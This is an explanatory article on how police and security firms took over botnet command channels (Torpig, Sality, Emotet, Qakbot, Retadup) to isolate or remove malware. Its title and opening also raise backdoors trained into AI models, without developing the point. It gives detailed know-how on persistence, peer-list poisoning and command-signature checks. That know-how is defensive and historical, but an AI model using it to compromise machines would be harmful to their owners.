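# Using an attacker's own access channel to repair compromised computers and AI models

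## How attackers keep access, and what it means to repair a machine through it

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Attackers who install it usually want to keep using the machine, so they maintain an access channel, which is any route by which they can still send commands or code to a compromised system. Since at least 2011, police forces, courts and security companies have taken over such channels and used them to switch off or remove malware, often without asking the machine's owner first. Court-authorised removals continue, and in November 2026 US authorities cleaned more than 100 servers, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). A related question is whether a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into an AI model could give the model's rightful operator a way to repair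 it.

### One infected computer

Torpig was a program that stole bank logins from Windows computers in the late 2000s. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took over one of its servers for ten days in 2009, and *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues) describes how an infection began. Someone visited an ordinary website that criminals had altered. Hidden code in the page made the browser fetch a script from the criminals' server, and the script tried one attack after another against defects in the browser and its plugins. If an attack worked, the computer downloaded an installer and ran it.

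The installer first sets up persistence, which means changing the computer's settings so that the malware starts again after a reboot. Torpig came with a program called Mebroot, which overwrote the Master Boot Record, the code a computer reads from its disk before it loads the operating system. The machine rebooted by itself a few minutes later. From then on, Mebroot started before Windows, and most antivirus tools missed it. Other malware uses simpler methods. *Emotet Loader Technical Analysis* (2022) reports that Emotet, for example, either creates a new Windows service or adds an entry to the Run key, a list of programs that Windows starts at login.

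Mebroot then contacted its command-and-control server, the computer from which an attacker sends orders or code to infected machines. It downloaded the Torpig modules and saved encrypted copies on the disk so that it would not have to download them again after a reboot. Every two hours after that, it reported which modules it had and collected any updates. Torpig contacted a separate server every 20 minutes to upload the data it had stolen. The computer was now a bot, part of a botnet, which is a set of infected machines that take orders from the same operator. The researchers counted more than 180,000 bots over the ten days.

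The first server an infected computer contacts can be another victim's machine. CISA and FBI analysts described how Qakbot's administrators used some infected computers to relay commands to the rest.

In all these cases the infected machine makes contact first, but with some access channels the attacker does. A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer that bypasses the normal login. On web servers it is often a web shell, a small script that runs whatever commands someone sends it over the web. According to the NSA's *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), attackers often create one by adding or changing a file in an existing web application, and its traffic blends in with that of the site's legitimate visitors. A web shell responds to anyone who knows its address and its password, if it has one.

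### Why malware accepts an update from a stranger

Operators build the update function so that they can replace old versions of their malware and add new modules. The weakness is in how the malware authenticates its operator.

Each Torpig bot computed a domain name from the current date and contacted the server at that domain. It accepted any server whose reply had the right format, without checking who owned it. The researchers worked out the formula and registered upcoming names before the criminals did, and the bots began reporting to them. Sality, a botnet that lasted more than 20 years, had a similar weakness. It had no central server. Its bots passed commands directly to one another and, according to SecurityWeek, did not verify each other's identity.

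A careful operator can prevent others from commanding a botnet by making the malware accept only commands digitally signed with the operator's secret key. Defenders who capture the botnet's domain name can still receive its traffic, but they cannot command it unless they also obtain the key or find a flaw in the signature check.

Controlling one channel also doesn't mean controlling the machine. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) report in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* that they controlled Torpig's upload server but not Mebroot's update server, which used much stronger encryption. On 4 February 2009 the criminals used Mebroot to send out a new version of Torpig with a different formula for the domain names, which ended the takeover. The researchers had registered names for three weeks but got only ten days of use from them. Defenders now plan for attackers having more than one channel.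 Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four separate command channels, and CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how the security company and its partners cut all four at the same moment in May 2026.

### What defenders can do, from a warning to a patch

Defenders who find an infection have roughly six options. They run here from the least intrusive to the most.

| Step | What changes on the infected machine | Does it need the attacker's channel? |
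|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | Nothing | No |
| Redirect traffic to a sinkhole | Usually nothing, though some botnets need a change to the bot's contact list | Yes, mainly to receive what the malware sends |
| Tell the malware to stop | The malware goes idle but stays installed | Yes, to send an order |
| Delete the malware | The malware's files go | Yes, unless the owner does it or grants access |
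| Change the machine's settings | For example, a network port closes | It needs some way to run commands, and the channel is one |
| Patch the flaw | The vendor's own software changes | No, though the channel could carry a patch |

Notifying the owners of infected machines is difficult because defenders usually know only an internet address, which doesn't reliably identify a machine. The Torpig researchers saw 182,914 bots and 1,247,642 addresses in the same ten days. One machine changed its address 694 times. An internet provider can match an address at a given hour to a customer, so many warnings go through providers.

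A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that infected machines connect to instead of the attacker's. The malware stays on the machine and keeps connecting, but it no longer receives the attacker's orders. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike redirected Sality's bots to a sinkhole by deleting entries from their lists of peers and inserting its own servers. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports that Sality's operator could reach more than 15,000 machines. Although a sinkhole changes little on the machine, it can expose the owner's private data to the defenders. Torpig's bots kept uploading stolen data during the takeover, so the university's server received almost 70 gigabytes of it, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions.

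When defenders send malware a command to stop, they begin to operate someone else's computer. The Justice Department announced in 2011 that the US government had seized five servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet and, with a court's permission, replaced them with substitutes. The substitutes sent the malware a command to disable itself temporarily. Permanent removal required the owners' consent. eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* reported about 19,000 uninstall commands, all sent to computers belonging to 24 owners. The two measures differ because of persistence, which lets a stopped program start again at the next reboot.

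Defenders can delete malware in two ways. If the malware has a built-in self-delete command, they can trigger it. French police and the FBI did this with PlugX, a Chinese espionage tool, which deleted the files it had created, stopped running and then removed itself, according to Courthouse News. Where no such command exists, or defenders prefer not to rely on the attacker's code, they can send their own removal program to disable or delete the malware. Computers infected with Qakbot downloaded an uninstall file from police-controlled servers in August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported. Computers infected with Emotet received theirs as a routine malware update. As Hasherezade and Segura pointed out, this meant the new code ran from the old code's location and could find what to remove.

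Changing settings alters the machine itself, not just the malware on it. When the FBI removed Cyclops Blink, malware that Russian military intelligence had placed on firewall devices, it also closed the management ports the operators had been using to get in. The Justice Department noted that an owner could undo this by restarting the device. Patching goes further, since it replaces part of the product the owner bought, and a bad patch can break it. Agencies have mostly left patching to owners and vendors.

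The order is therefore only approximate. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021), a policy paper from a German think tank, treats intrusiveness and reversibility as separate tests, and an action can pass one and fail the other. Closing a port interferes with the owner's configuration but is undone by a restart, while deleting a malicious file removes nothing the owner wanted but is hard to reverse. Consent is a third test, and the security researcher David Dittrich bases his main distinction on it. He places disabling malware in the top level of his four-level scale, among actions outside the defender's own authority and without the cooperation of the machines' owners. Herpig similarly warns against presuming an owner's cooperation with a removal just because the owner would probably welcome the result.

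In the United States, a court can allow access without that consent by issuing a search warrant under Rule 41. Since the rule changed in 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote access to hacked computers in many districts at once.

### The channel, the flaw and the password

Police can get into an infected computer by three different routes, and closing one does not close the others. News reports tend to call all three "hacking."

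On the Torpig victim's computer, the flaw was the defect in the browser or plugin that let the first script run. The channel was the malware's later contact with its command-and-control servers. Torpig had also copied the victim's passwords and sent them away, and they would work from any computer. If defenders had sent an uninstall command, the channel they used would have closed, but the criminals would still have had the passwords. The defect would also have remained, so the same web page could have infected the machine again the next day. Mebroot's operators could probably also have reinstalled Torpig through their separate channel, which made contact every two hours.

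Stolen passwords cause trouble the longest because their use looks normal. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that intruders with legitimate credentials may choose not to use malware, making them harder to detect. Attackers can also create accounts or enable existing ones. Later versions of Torpig enabled a dormant Windows support account so that the criminals could operate the machine remotely, as if they were sitting in front of it. A defender who deletes malware through the malware's own channel has no particular reason to notice such an account, because it is a separate access channel.

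Coverage of the FBI's 2021 removal of web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers shows how the routes get confused. The FBI sent a delete command through each shell, and the Justice Department stated that it had neither fixed the Exchange flaws nor looked for other malware, yet one critique cited by Herpig is titled "Hack-to-Patch by Law Enforcement Is a Dangerous Practice". The word "flaw" can also mislead. The antivirus company Avast removed the Retadup worm from an estimated 850,000 systems in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Avast Commandeers Cryptomining Botnet With 850,000 Systems* reported that Avast exploited a flaw, but the flaw was in the criminals' own command-and-control server, so Avast did not need to break into the victims' machines.

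A removal notice is therefore a reason for the owner to start checking. HealthITSecurity's *NSA Shares Guide to Web Shell, Malware Vulnerabilities, Mitigation* quotes the NSA's warning that if a clean-up misses part of the intrusion, attackers may regain access through other channels, either immediately or later.

### Why defenders do not leave it to the owner

The simplest reason attackers keep access is that many owners never find out, because malware such as PlugX and Sality gives them little to notice. Security reports on PlugX had been public for years, yet the Justice Department described the owners of computers that still carried it as typically unaware. The department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes Sality's victims in almost the same words.

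Other owners are warned, but their machines stay compromised. Exchange administrators removed thousands of web shells in March 2021, but hundreds remained at the end of the month, and their owners appeared unable to remove them. The Cyclops Blink devices are a better test of notification because the conditions were nearly ideal. US and British agencies published an advisory on 23 February 2022, and the manufacturer, WatchGuard, released detection and removal tools the same day. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but by mid-March most of those originally compromised were still infected.

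An owner's inaction also harms other people. Gootloader's operators used their botnet to infect more computers and sold access to those machines to ransomware gangs. The Justice Department counts at least 44 American ransomware victims, with losses of about $28.8 million. This harm to others is the best argument for acting without waiting for the owner's consent, and the argument is weaker for malware that harms only the machine's owner.

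Repairing a machine this way also risks breaking it. Stone-Gross and colleagues could have sent Torpig's victims an uninstall command, but decided not to because it might have had unpredictable effects on computers they knew almost nothing about. That was sensible for a university team with no court order and no way to help someone whose machine failed. They instead gave what they had learned to the banks and the police. In February 2009 they had seen about 49,000 infected machines online at a typical moment, and in November the figure was roughly 50,000.

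## How defenders take control of the channel

The way defenders gain control depends on how the malware and its operator connect. If infected machines contact a fixed server, police can seize it, as they did with Emotet. If the machines contact a domain name, defenders can register it before the criminals do, as the Torpig researchers did, or a court can order the registry that manages the name to redirect it. PlugX kept contacting an IP address that its operators had abandoned, so anyone who leased the address could receive the traffic. Defenders who learn a web shell's address and any password it has can send it the same commands the attacker would.

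A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and exchanges orders with them. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues identify two weaknesses that all such networks share. The machines have to cooperate with one another, and they cannot check one another's identity, because that would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid. Defenders can therefore join by using the botnet's own protocol. Symantec's *Sality Botnet* describes how a researcher worked out the format of Sality's messages from the malware's code and wrote his own client. He ran it for two days and collected about 12,000 addresses.

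Those addresses all belonged to machines that anyone could reach directly from the internet. Most infected machines are behind a home router or company firewall that blocks incoming contact, so to reach most of a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders have to wait for the machines to contact them. Rossow and colleagues measured the difference over 24 hours in November 2012. A program that asked Sality's bots for addresses found 22,351 on the larger of Sality's two networks, while a fake peer that waited for bots to contact it logged 912,090 addresses. Machines that change addresses inflate both figures, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

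### Whether the malware checks who sent a command

A bot may reject commands from a defender who has connected to it. The Storm botnet, which appeared in 2007, did not check where its commands came from, however, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could send its bots a program and have them run it. Defenders could have sent Storm a removal program the same way.

Digital signatures prevent defenders from sending their own commands to the bots. The operator signs each message with a secret key and puts the matching public key into every copy of the malware. Defenders who take apart a captured bot get only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. Encryption alone protects the operator much less, since every bot must contain whatever it needs to decrypt messages, and researchers can extract it. By late 2012, all the active peer-to-peer botnets that Rossow and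 colleagues studied used signed commands. Conficker, a worm also known as Downadup, signed its payload files too, and according to Symantec's *The Downadup Codex*, only the worm's creators had the key.

A signed command can still be vulnerable to replay, in which someone records it and sends it again. Rossow and colleagues found this weakness in three botnets, including GameOver Zeus. Replay helps defenders only if the operator has already signed a useful command, such as one to stop.

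Signatures also don't protect the bots' peer lists. The bots update these lists as machines connect and disconnect, so the operator cannot sign every change. Defenders can replace the real peers on the lists with their own servers, a technique known as peer-list manipulation. The bots then stop receiving the operator's signed orders, though they still reject unsigned ones.

### GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

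GameOver Zeus stole banking logins. In *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014), the FBI agent cited estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers and described the botnet's peer-to-peer design as a direct response to server seizures. Each bot kept a list of other bots' IDs and addresses, and when it received a request from a listed ID, it updated the address stored with that ID. Rossow and colleagues had tested an attack that sent requests under other bots' IDs, so the receiving bots replaced the real addresses with the researchers' own.

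The backup channel was harder to deal with. A bot that went seven days without an update tried a set of built-in addresses, then domain names from a formula that produced 1,000 a week. Defenders had to block those names as well. In 2014 the Justice Department obtained court orders to redirect the bots' traffic to clean servers, according to eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*. Brett Stone-Gross, who had worked on the Torpig takeover, warned that nothing prevented the criminals from building a new botnet.

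Researchers sinkholed the first two versions of Kelihos, a botnet used mainly for spam, in September 2011 and March 2012, but new versions followed. When the FBI acted against Kelihos in April 2017, Peterson, in *Application for a Search Warrant*, estimated that it had infected between 25,000 and 100,000 computers. About nine in ten were behind routers and regularly contacted the rest to exchange lists of peers. The FBI planned to join these exchanges and reply with the address of its own sinkhole. Its replies would contain no commands, and the only other thing it would change on the computers, if necessary, was a list of addresses they were to avoid.

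Kelihos also had backup domains, which its administrators called "Golden Parachute Domains", and the government asked a court to redirect those too. The government wanted to keep the plan secret until the operation was under way because the operator could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reported 50,541 infections contacting the sinkhole.

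### How CrowdStrike isolated Sality

Sality was harder to isolate because its bots keep a score for each peer. It began in 2003 as a virus that infects program files. Falliere's *Sality* (2011), a technical paper for the security company Symantec, dates its peer-to-peer network to about 2008, when the malware's developer needed to replace fixed download addresses that defenders could easily block. The network distributes lists of web addresses from which each bot downloads and runs malware. Two separate Sality networks, versions 3 and 4, were still active in August 2026.

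A Sality bot stores the addresses of up to 1,000 "super peers", infected machines that others can reach directly. It contacts each of them every 40 minutes, adding a point to the peer's score for a correct reply and subtracting one for silence or a malformed reply. The bot recommends a peer to other bots only if its score is positive, and a newly learned peer can replace an existing one only if the latter's score is negative. In the versions Falliere studied, a bot discarded peers whose score fell to −30, provided its list was long enough.

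This scoring protects established peers. A bot makes 36 checks a day, so a super peer that has answered for ten days has about 360 points, unless something caps the score. It would have to miss checks for another ten days before a newcomer could replace it. Defenders who waited for the scores to fall would give the operator plenty of time to notice.

Rossow and colleagues found a quicker way. When a bot contacts other bots, its announcement includes its port, the number that identifies where on a machine a program receives messages. The researchers sent announcements that appeared to come from a real super peer but contained a different port. The receiving bot changed the port in its list and could no longer reach that peer. The method worked only on bots the researchers could contact directly, and the researchers still judged Sality "extremely resilient to sinkholing". Tillmann Werner, one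 of the researchers, was at CrowdStrike and later called the 2026 operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

CrowdStrike doesn't give the exact messages it used, but it describes the main steps:

1. CrowdStrike set up servers that responded correctly to Sality's protocol, and the bots accepted them as peers.
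2. It targeted the super peers first, because they carried the network's traffic. During the 40-minute checks it invalidated the real entries in their lists. Peers that fail these checks lose reputation, and the bots eventually remove them.
3. It inserted its sinkholes into the emptied lists. In the earlier experiments by Rossow and colleagues, sinkholes that followed the protocol strictly earned high scores, and bots passed their addresses on to machines behind routers.
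4. It could not contact most of the infected machines, because they were behind firewalls or routers. It waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their own checks, and then cleared the other peers from their lists.

Even when isolated from one another, the bots could still have downloaded new malware from the addresses on their latest list. To prevent this, the Justice Department and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against Sality's domains as part of the same operation.

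### Why the malware stayed on the machines

CrowdStrike could exchange messages with Sality's bots, but that did not let it send them a removal program. Every copy of Sality contains a public key for RSA, a widely used signature method. A bot accepts a new list of download addresses only if the list has a valid signature and a higher serial number than the bot's current list. The signature also covers the serial number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old list. Falliere (2010), in *All-in-One Malware*, explains that the signatures are meant to stop rival gangs or security researchers from taking over the botnet. Kleissner (2015), in a conference talk titled *Sality*, ruled out controlling the peer-to-peer network without the secret key.

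CrowdStrike doesn't say why it left the malware in place. The signature check alone could explain the decision, but so could legal limits or the risk of damaging machines.

Version 3 checked the signature on the list of addresses but did not check the files it downloaded from them, according to Falliere's 2011 paper. Anyone who took over one of the download sites could therefore replace the malware there with another program. In 2012 an anonymous poster published tools for doing this with a removal program made by the antivirus company AVG, according to The Register's *Sality botnet takedown plans posted online* (2012). Liam O Murchu, a manager at Symantec, thought the attack would probably work, but warned that someone else could use it to install malware and that the side effects on infected systems and networks could be large.

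Kleissner also objected that defenders would have to take over legitimate websites that the criminals had hacked, although some of the domains had expired and could be registered. Version 4 removed the weakness by also checking the files' signatures. The authorities seized some Sality domains in 2026, so they might have been able to send a removal program to version 3 machines. This is uncertain because CrowdStrike describes the keys in both versions as verifying payload signatures, which could mean the signatures of the files as well as the lists.

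The malware therefore stayed on the machines, and CrowdStrike warned that it was still active. For the past eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, a program that detects when a user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's. EggJagger can probably keep doing this without new commands, so isolation may not have stopped thefts on machines that already had it.

Sality may also keep infecting files. The versions Falliere studied stopped when their peer lists were empty, but the operation put sinkholes in the lists. Newly infected files would carry the sinkholes' addresses, which would make those files less useful to the operator. The operator remains at large. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is working with internet providers to warn the machines' owners.

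### How Retadup was removed

Retadup was much easier to remove than Sality, although it had infected roughly 50 times as many machines as were left in Sality's network in August 2026. The worm spread between Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and usually installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the criminals. Each copy regularly sent a web request to its command-and-control server and carried out whatever command came back. In 2019 Avast's researchers found a design flaw in this exchange that would let whoever controlled the server remove the malware, as they explain in *Putting an end to Retadup* (2019), now on the website of Avast's parent company, Gen Digital.

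Most of the servers were in France, so Avast contacted the French Gendarmerie at the end of March. The gendarmes obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company and gave Avast the parts that contained no private information about victims. While the Gendarmerie presented the plan to a prosecutor, Avast tested it on its own machines. Both had to avoid alerting the criminals, who might have responded by sending ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers.

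According to Dark Reading's *AV Vendor, French Gendarmerie Take Down a Transnational Worm*, the Gendarmerie received approval in July and replaced the criminals' server with one that Avast had prepared. When an infected machine made its usual request, the server's reply caused the malware to destroy itself. By 28 August this had neutralised more than 850,000 infections. Each request included an ID based partly on the serial number of the computer's hard disk, so Avast could tell machines apart even when their internet addresses changed.

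Avast did not disclose the exact flaw, but said that using it did not require running extra code on victims' machines. Defenders could probably also have sent a removal program, because one of Retadup's commands made a machine download and run a file, and Avast describes the commands as encoded but does not mention a signature. Encoding disguises a command's text but does not prove who sent it. The self-destruct method was more cautious because it avoided running a new program on hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar computers.

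The table compares the main types of channel. Isolation lasts only if defenders also block any backup channels.

| Type of channel | What the defender must hold | Isolation | Stop or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or domain, sender not checked (Retadup) | The server or the domain | Yes | Yes, if the malware has a suitable command or flaw, or can run new code |
| Server or domain, signed commands | The server or domain, plus the secret key to send orders | Yes | Only with the key or a flaw in the check |
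| Web shell | Its address and any password | Not while the shell still works for the attacker | Yes, by sending a delete command |
| Peer-to-peer, unsigned commands (Storm) | A program that uses the botnet's protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Peer-to-peer, signed commands (GameOver Zeus, Kelihos, Sality) | A program that uses the protocol, and sinkholes that stay online | Yes | Only with the key or a way around the check, such as Sality version 3's download sites |

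## Replacing malware with a removal program: Emotet and Qakbot

Avast made Retadup destroy itself without running new code on anyone's computer. The police who took over Emotet in 2021 and Qakbot in 2023 instead wrote their own programs and had the botnets deliver them. Both botnets spread through spam emails, and their operators sold access to the infected machines to ransomware gangs and other criminals. To do this, the operators needed a dependable way to install new software on every machine, and the police used the same mechanism to remove the malware.

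### The takeover in January 2021

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program that stole bank logins, but it became mainly a loader, which installs other malware. In 2017 it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses, according to FBI agent Blair Newman's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021).

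Newman describes three tiers of servers. Each infected computer held a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes. Most Tier 1 servers were web servers whose owners apparently did not know they had been hacked. The Tier 1 servers and the rented Tier 2 servers forwarded encrypted traffic to Tier 3, where the operators issued their instructions. The lists contained IP addresses rather than domain names, so police could not ask a registry to redirect the traffic. In *Gefangen im Netz*, a talk to German computer scientists, the Frankfurt prosecutor Linda Bertram (2022) added that the infrastructure changed constantly.

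German authorities had been investigating Emotet since August 2018. According to Bertram, a tip led them to a server in Brazil that distributed Emotet-related malware and had publicly readable logs. Those logs led investigators to a server in Germany, which yielded no further leads. The federal police's analysis of the malware was more productive, and investigators went on to monitor many more servers.

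Authorities from eight countries took part in the takeover, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 26 January 2021 German officers seized 17 servers, and BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reported that investigators also took control of the infrastructure from a suspected operator in Ukraine. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. Dutch police said they had placed a software update on these servers that every infected computer would fetch automatically (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2021).

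Police had to keep some of the criminals' control servers running because, as security journalist Brian Krebs noted, the operation could not continue if they all went offline. A Swiss tracking service listed about 98 active Emotet control servers before 25 January and 20 after the takeover, but outsiders could not tell which of the 20 the police were running.

Reports also differed on who was behind the update, with some crediting the Dutch police and others Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). Both were probably involved, since the Dutch police described placing the update on their servers and a Europol spokesperson confirmed to SearchSecurity (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*) that the BKA had led the removal. The German site netzpolitik.org argued in *Schlagwort* that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers.

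### Inside the police file

On or about 26 January, officers outside the United States replaced the Emotet malware stored on one of the seized servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file during an update that the criminals had already programmed. According to Newman's affidavit, the file replaced the malware's encryption keys and swapped its list of the criminals' servers for a list of police servers. The police servers recorded each computer's IP address so that someone could warn its owner, but they collected no content and forwarded nothing.

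The file did more than the affidavit describes. Hasherezade and Segura analysed a copy and found a timed removal routine in it. The file was a DLL, a Windows code library that other programs load, with the internal name EmotetLoader.dll. It had three entry points, but all of them led to the same function, which did three things:

1. It started a background task that compared the computer's clock with 25 April 2021. If the date had passed, the task removed Emotet's startup settings and ended the program, so the other two steps never ran. Otherwise the task kept checking.
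2. It looked up which program had started it. It checked for explorer.exe, the Windows desktop, and services.exe, which starts Windows services, and read the settings passed to that program.
3. It decrypted a second library, X.dll, from inside itself and ran it in memory.

X.dll was very similar to ordinary Emotet. Earlier versions of the malware had contained a library with the same name, and X.dll used the same methods as they did to confuse analysts. If it was not yet installed, it gave itself a random name, moved to a new folder, set up persistence and restarted from there. Once installed, it contacted its command-and-control server, which now belonged to the police.

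Until 25 April, the infected computers were still running a program close to Emotet, but under different control. This also applied to newly infected computers. Hasherezade and Segura recorded the traffic of a system infected through a malicious document as it downloaded the police file and contacted a police server. Opening an old Emotet email in February could therefore have connected a computer to the police instead of the criminals.

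### Why an update can find the old copy

Emotet was awkward to remove with a separate tool, which would have had to search for a file without knowing its name or exact location. If Emotet had administrator rights, it installed itself in a Windows system folder and started as a service. Otherwise, it installed itself in the user's application data folder and started through the Run registry key. In both cases it chose a random folder name, file name and file extension.

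The police file avoided that search because it was an update and therefore ran from the old copy's folder. The police did not know which of the two startup methods Emotet had used on a particular machine, so their removal routine handled both.

Analysts first reported the removal date as 25 March because the code gave the month as 3. The code counted months from zero, so 3 meant April. BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* (2021) was among the reports that first gave March and then corrected it.

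### What disappeared on 25 April

SearchSecurity reported that the removal took place at 1 p.m. by each computer's own clock. A computer that was off then would presumably have run the routine when it next started, because the persistence settings would still have launched the file and the date check would have passed.

The routine deleted the Emotet service and the Run key entry, tried to move the police file to the computer's temporary folder, and then ended the program. The move failed because of a programming mistake. The code asked Windows for an unused file name but passed a 0 where it needed a 1, so Windows also created a file with that name, and the name was taken when the code tried to use it. The police file stayed in the installation folder. Hasherezade and Segura considered it harmless because nothing would start it again.

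Bertram told her audience that the police program had ended all of Emotet's processes and their persistence, while the original Emotet file also remained on each system, in quarantine. On 16 April, nine days before the removal, the BKA published a YARA signature to help with the clean-up. A YARA signature is a pattern that scanning tools use to recognise a particular file.

Some press reports made the cleanup sound more thorough than it was. PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence* described a routine that "wiped" the infection, and SearchSecurity reported that police had uninstalled all remaining Emotet malware worldwide. "Uninstalled" is defensible, since Emotet no longer ran, but "wiped" is misleading. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) more accurately reported that the command removed the Run key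 entry and the services but left other files. An administrator who found an Emotet file in May 2021 could therefore have been looking at the remains of an old infection, and perhaps at useful evidence of when it began.

Police also left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed, which could include the banking trojan TrickBot, the Ryuk ransomware or Qakbot. In January, KrebsOnSecurity had warned that some victims might have to rebuild their computers completely. Emotet had also stolen passwords, and the Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether their email address was in the seized data. TrickBot infections later gave Emotet a way back, as Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2021), warned that November.

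It is less clear whether the removal ran on American machines. Newman's affidavit describes cutting computers off from the botnet but doesn't mention a removal in April. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice for water utilities, noted uncertainty about whether the removal covered devices in the United States. American machines probably did run it, because the affidavit describes one file for victims worldwide, and the file that Hasherezade and Segura analysed checked only the date before removing Emotet.

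### How many computers the file reached

Accounts of the operation use several numbers that measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | IP addresses worldwide of computers that appeared to have Emotet | April 2020 to January 2021 |
| About 1 million | Press estimate of the botnet's size, repeated as the number cleaned | January and April 2021 |
| More than 50,000 | Systems that police redirected to their own servers | By 16 April 2021 |
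| More than 45,000 | Computers in the United States that appeared to be infected | January 2021 |
| About 2,000 | Computers in the United States that received the police file | 26 January to 19 February 2021 |

The largest figure covers more than nine months, so it includes computers whose owners had removed Emotet before police acted. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives it as a number of computers in its headline, but investigators had counted IP addresses. As with Torpig, computers changing addresses could have inflated the count considerably. Several computers can also share one address, which would lower the count.

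The estimate of one million is for a single moment, which could explain why it is smaller, but it is weak evidence of how many machines police cleaned. On 27 January, one day after the takeover, KrebsOnSecurity was already reporting that the action could help quarantine more than a million systems, when few computers could have fetched the file. SecurityWeek gave about the same number in April for the computers being cleaned, but did not explain how they were counted.

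The police's count suggests that the file reached tens of thousands of machines. That count could be too low, because some computers may have received the file but failed to contact a police server. But the American figures also suggest that its reach was limited. After more than three weeks, only about 2,000 of the 45,000 computers had received the file. To get it, a computer had to be switched on and reach a server that carried it. Newman applied for a fourth warrant on 22 February because thousands of computers known to have been infected still had not received the file.

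### Why police waited three months

When SearchSecurity asked the BKA about the delay, a spokesperson pointed to a January press release. According to the release, police needed to identify the affected systems so that they could secure evidence and users could clean their computers completely. An infected computer revealed its IP address each time it contacted a police server. The BKA passed German addresses to the BSI, which notified the internet providers and asked them to tell their customers.

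Hasherezade and Segura suggested a related reason, that system administrators needed time to investigate and check for other infections. Removing Emotet immediately would have taken away an obvious sign that a computer needed checking, while leaving any TrickBot or ransomware in place. This is a good argument for some delay, but neither explanation shows why it had to be three months, and the BKA did not address the choice of date in its answer.

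A drawback of the delay was that, for up to three months, a program that was mostly Emotet ran on other people's computers and contacted servers the owners had not chosen. The criminals could not use it because the police had changed the keys and server addresses, but this was safe only while the police controlled both.

### How the FBI redirected Qakbot

Emotet had helped spread Qakbot, and the removal of Emotet in April 2021 left Qakbot on any computer that had both. By 2023, ransomware groups including Conti, REvil and Black Basta had used Qakbot. The FBI found records of fees paid to Qakbot's administrators between October 2021 and April 2023. Those fees corresponded to about $58 million in ransoms.

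The FBI got into Qakbot's network through the administrators' own computers. An agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) describes how access to those computers led investigators to servers around the world. One server had 12 virtual Windows machines, each with a different antivirus program. The agent believed the administrators used this server to test whether antivirus software would detect newly disguised copies of Qakbot. If so, many owners of infected computers could not have relied on their antivirus program to find the infection.

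The FBI also learned the botnet's encryption keys, which let it use commands already built into Qakbot. An application for a separate warrant, dated 21 August 2023 and released by the US Department of Justice (2023), sets out the plan. Like Emotet, Qakbot had three tiers, but its Tier 1 consisted of the infected computers that acted as relays, each running an extra "supernode" module. Each infected computer had a list of roughly 10 to 20 of these relays and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

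The plan had four steps:

1. The FBI would identify the computers currently acting as relays.
2. It would contact each relay and order it to install an FBI version of the supernode module. This contained a new encryption key, so the administrators could no longer communicate with the relay.
3. It would tell the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the administrators' Tier 2 servers.
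4. When an infected computer next made contact through a relay, the FBI server would tell it to download an uninstaller.

The order was important because if the FBI had started delivering the uninstaller before replacing the key, the administrators could have noticed and used the relays to send out a new version of Qakbot. The criminals behind Torpig had ended the university researchers' takeover with that kind of update.

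Under this plan, the relay owners' computers would carry the FBI's traffic and help deliver the uninstaller to other people's computers. This was more intrusive than the Emotet operation in one respect, because FBI computers would contact the relays directly and instruct them to install software instead of waiting for them to request an update. But most infected computers had only the relays' addresses, and using the relays meant the FBI didn't have to contact each computer separately.

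### What the Qakbot uninstaller left behind

The agent described the uninstaller as a way to "untether" a computer from the botnet so that Qakbot could not install anything else. The application doesn't list the files or settings the uninstaller would delete, so it doesn't show whether inactive pieces of Qakbot remained, as they did with Emotet. It makes clear that the uninstaller would not remove other malware that had arrived through Qakbot, such as ransomware or programs that steal passwords. The FBI server would record the computers' IP addresses so that officials could notify the owners, but would not copy the computers' contents.

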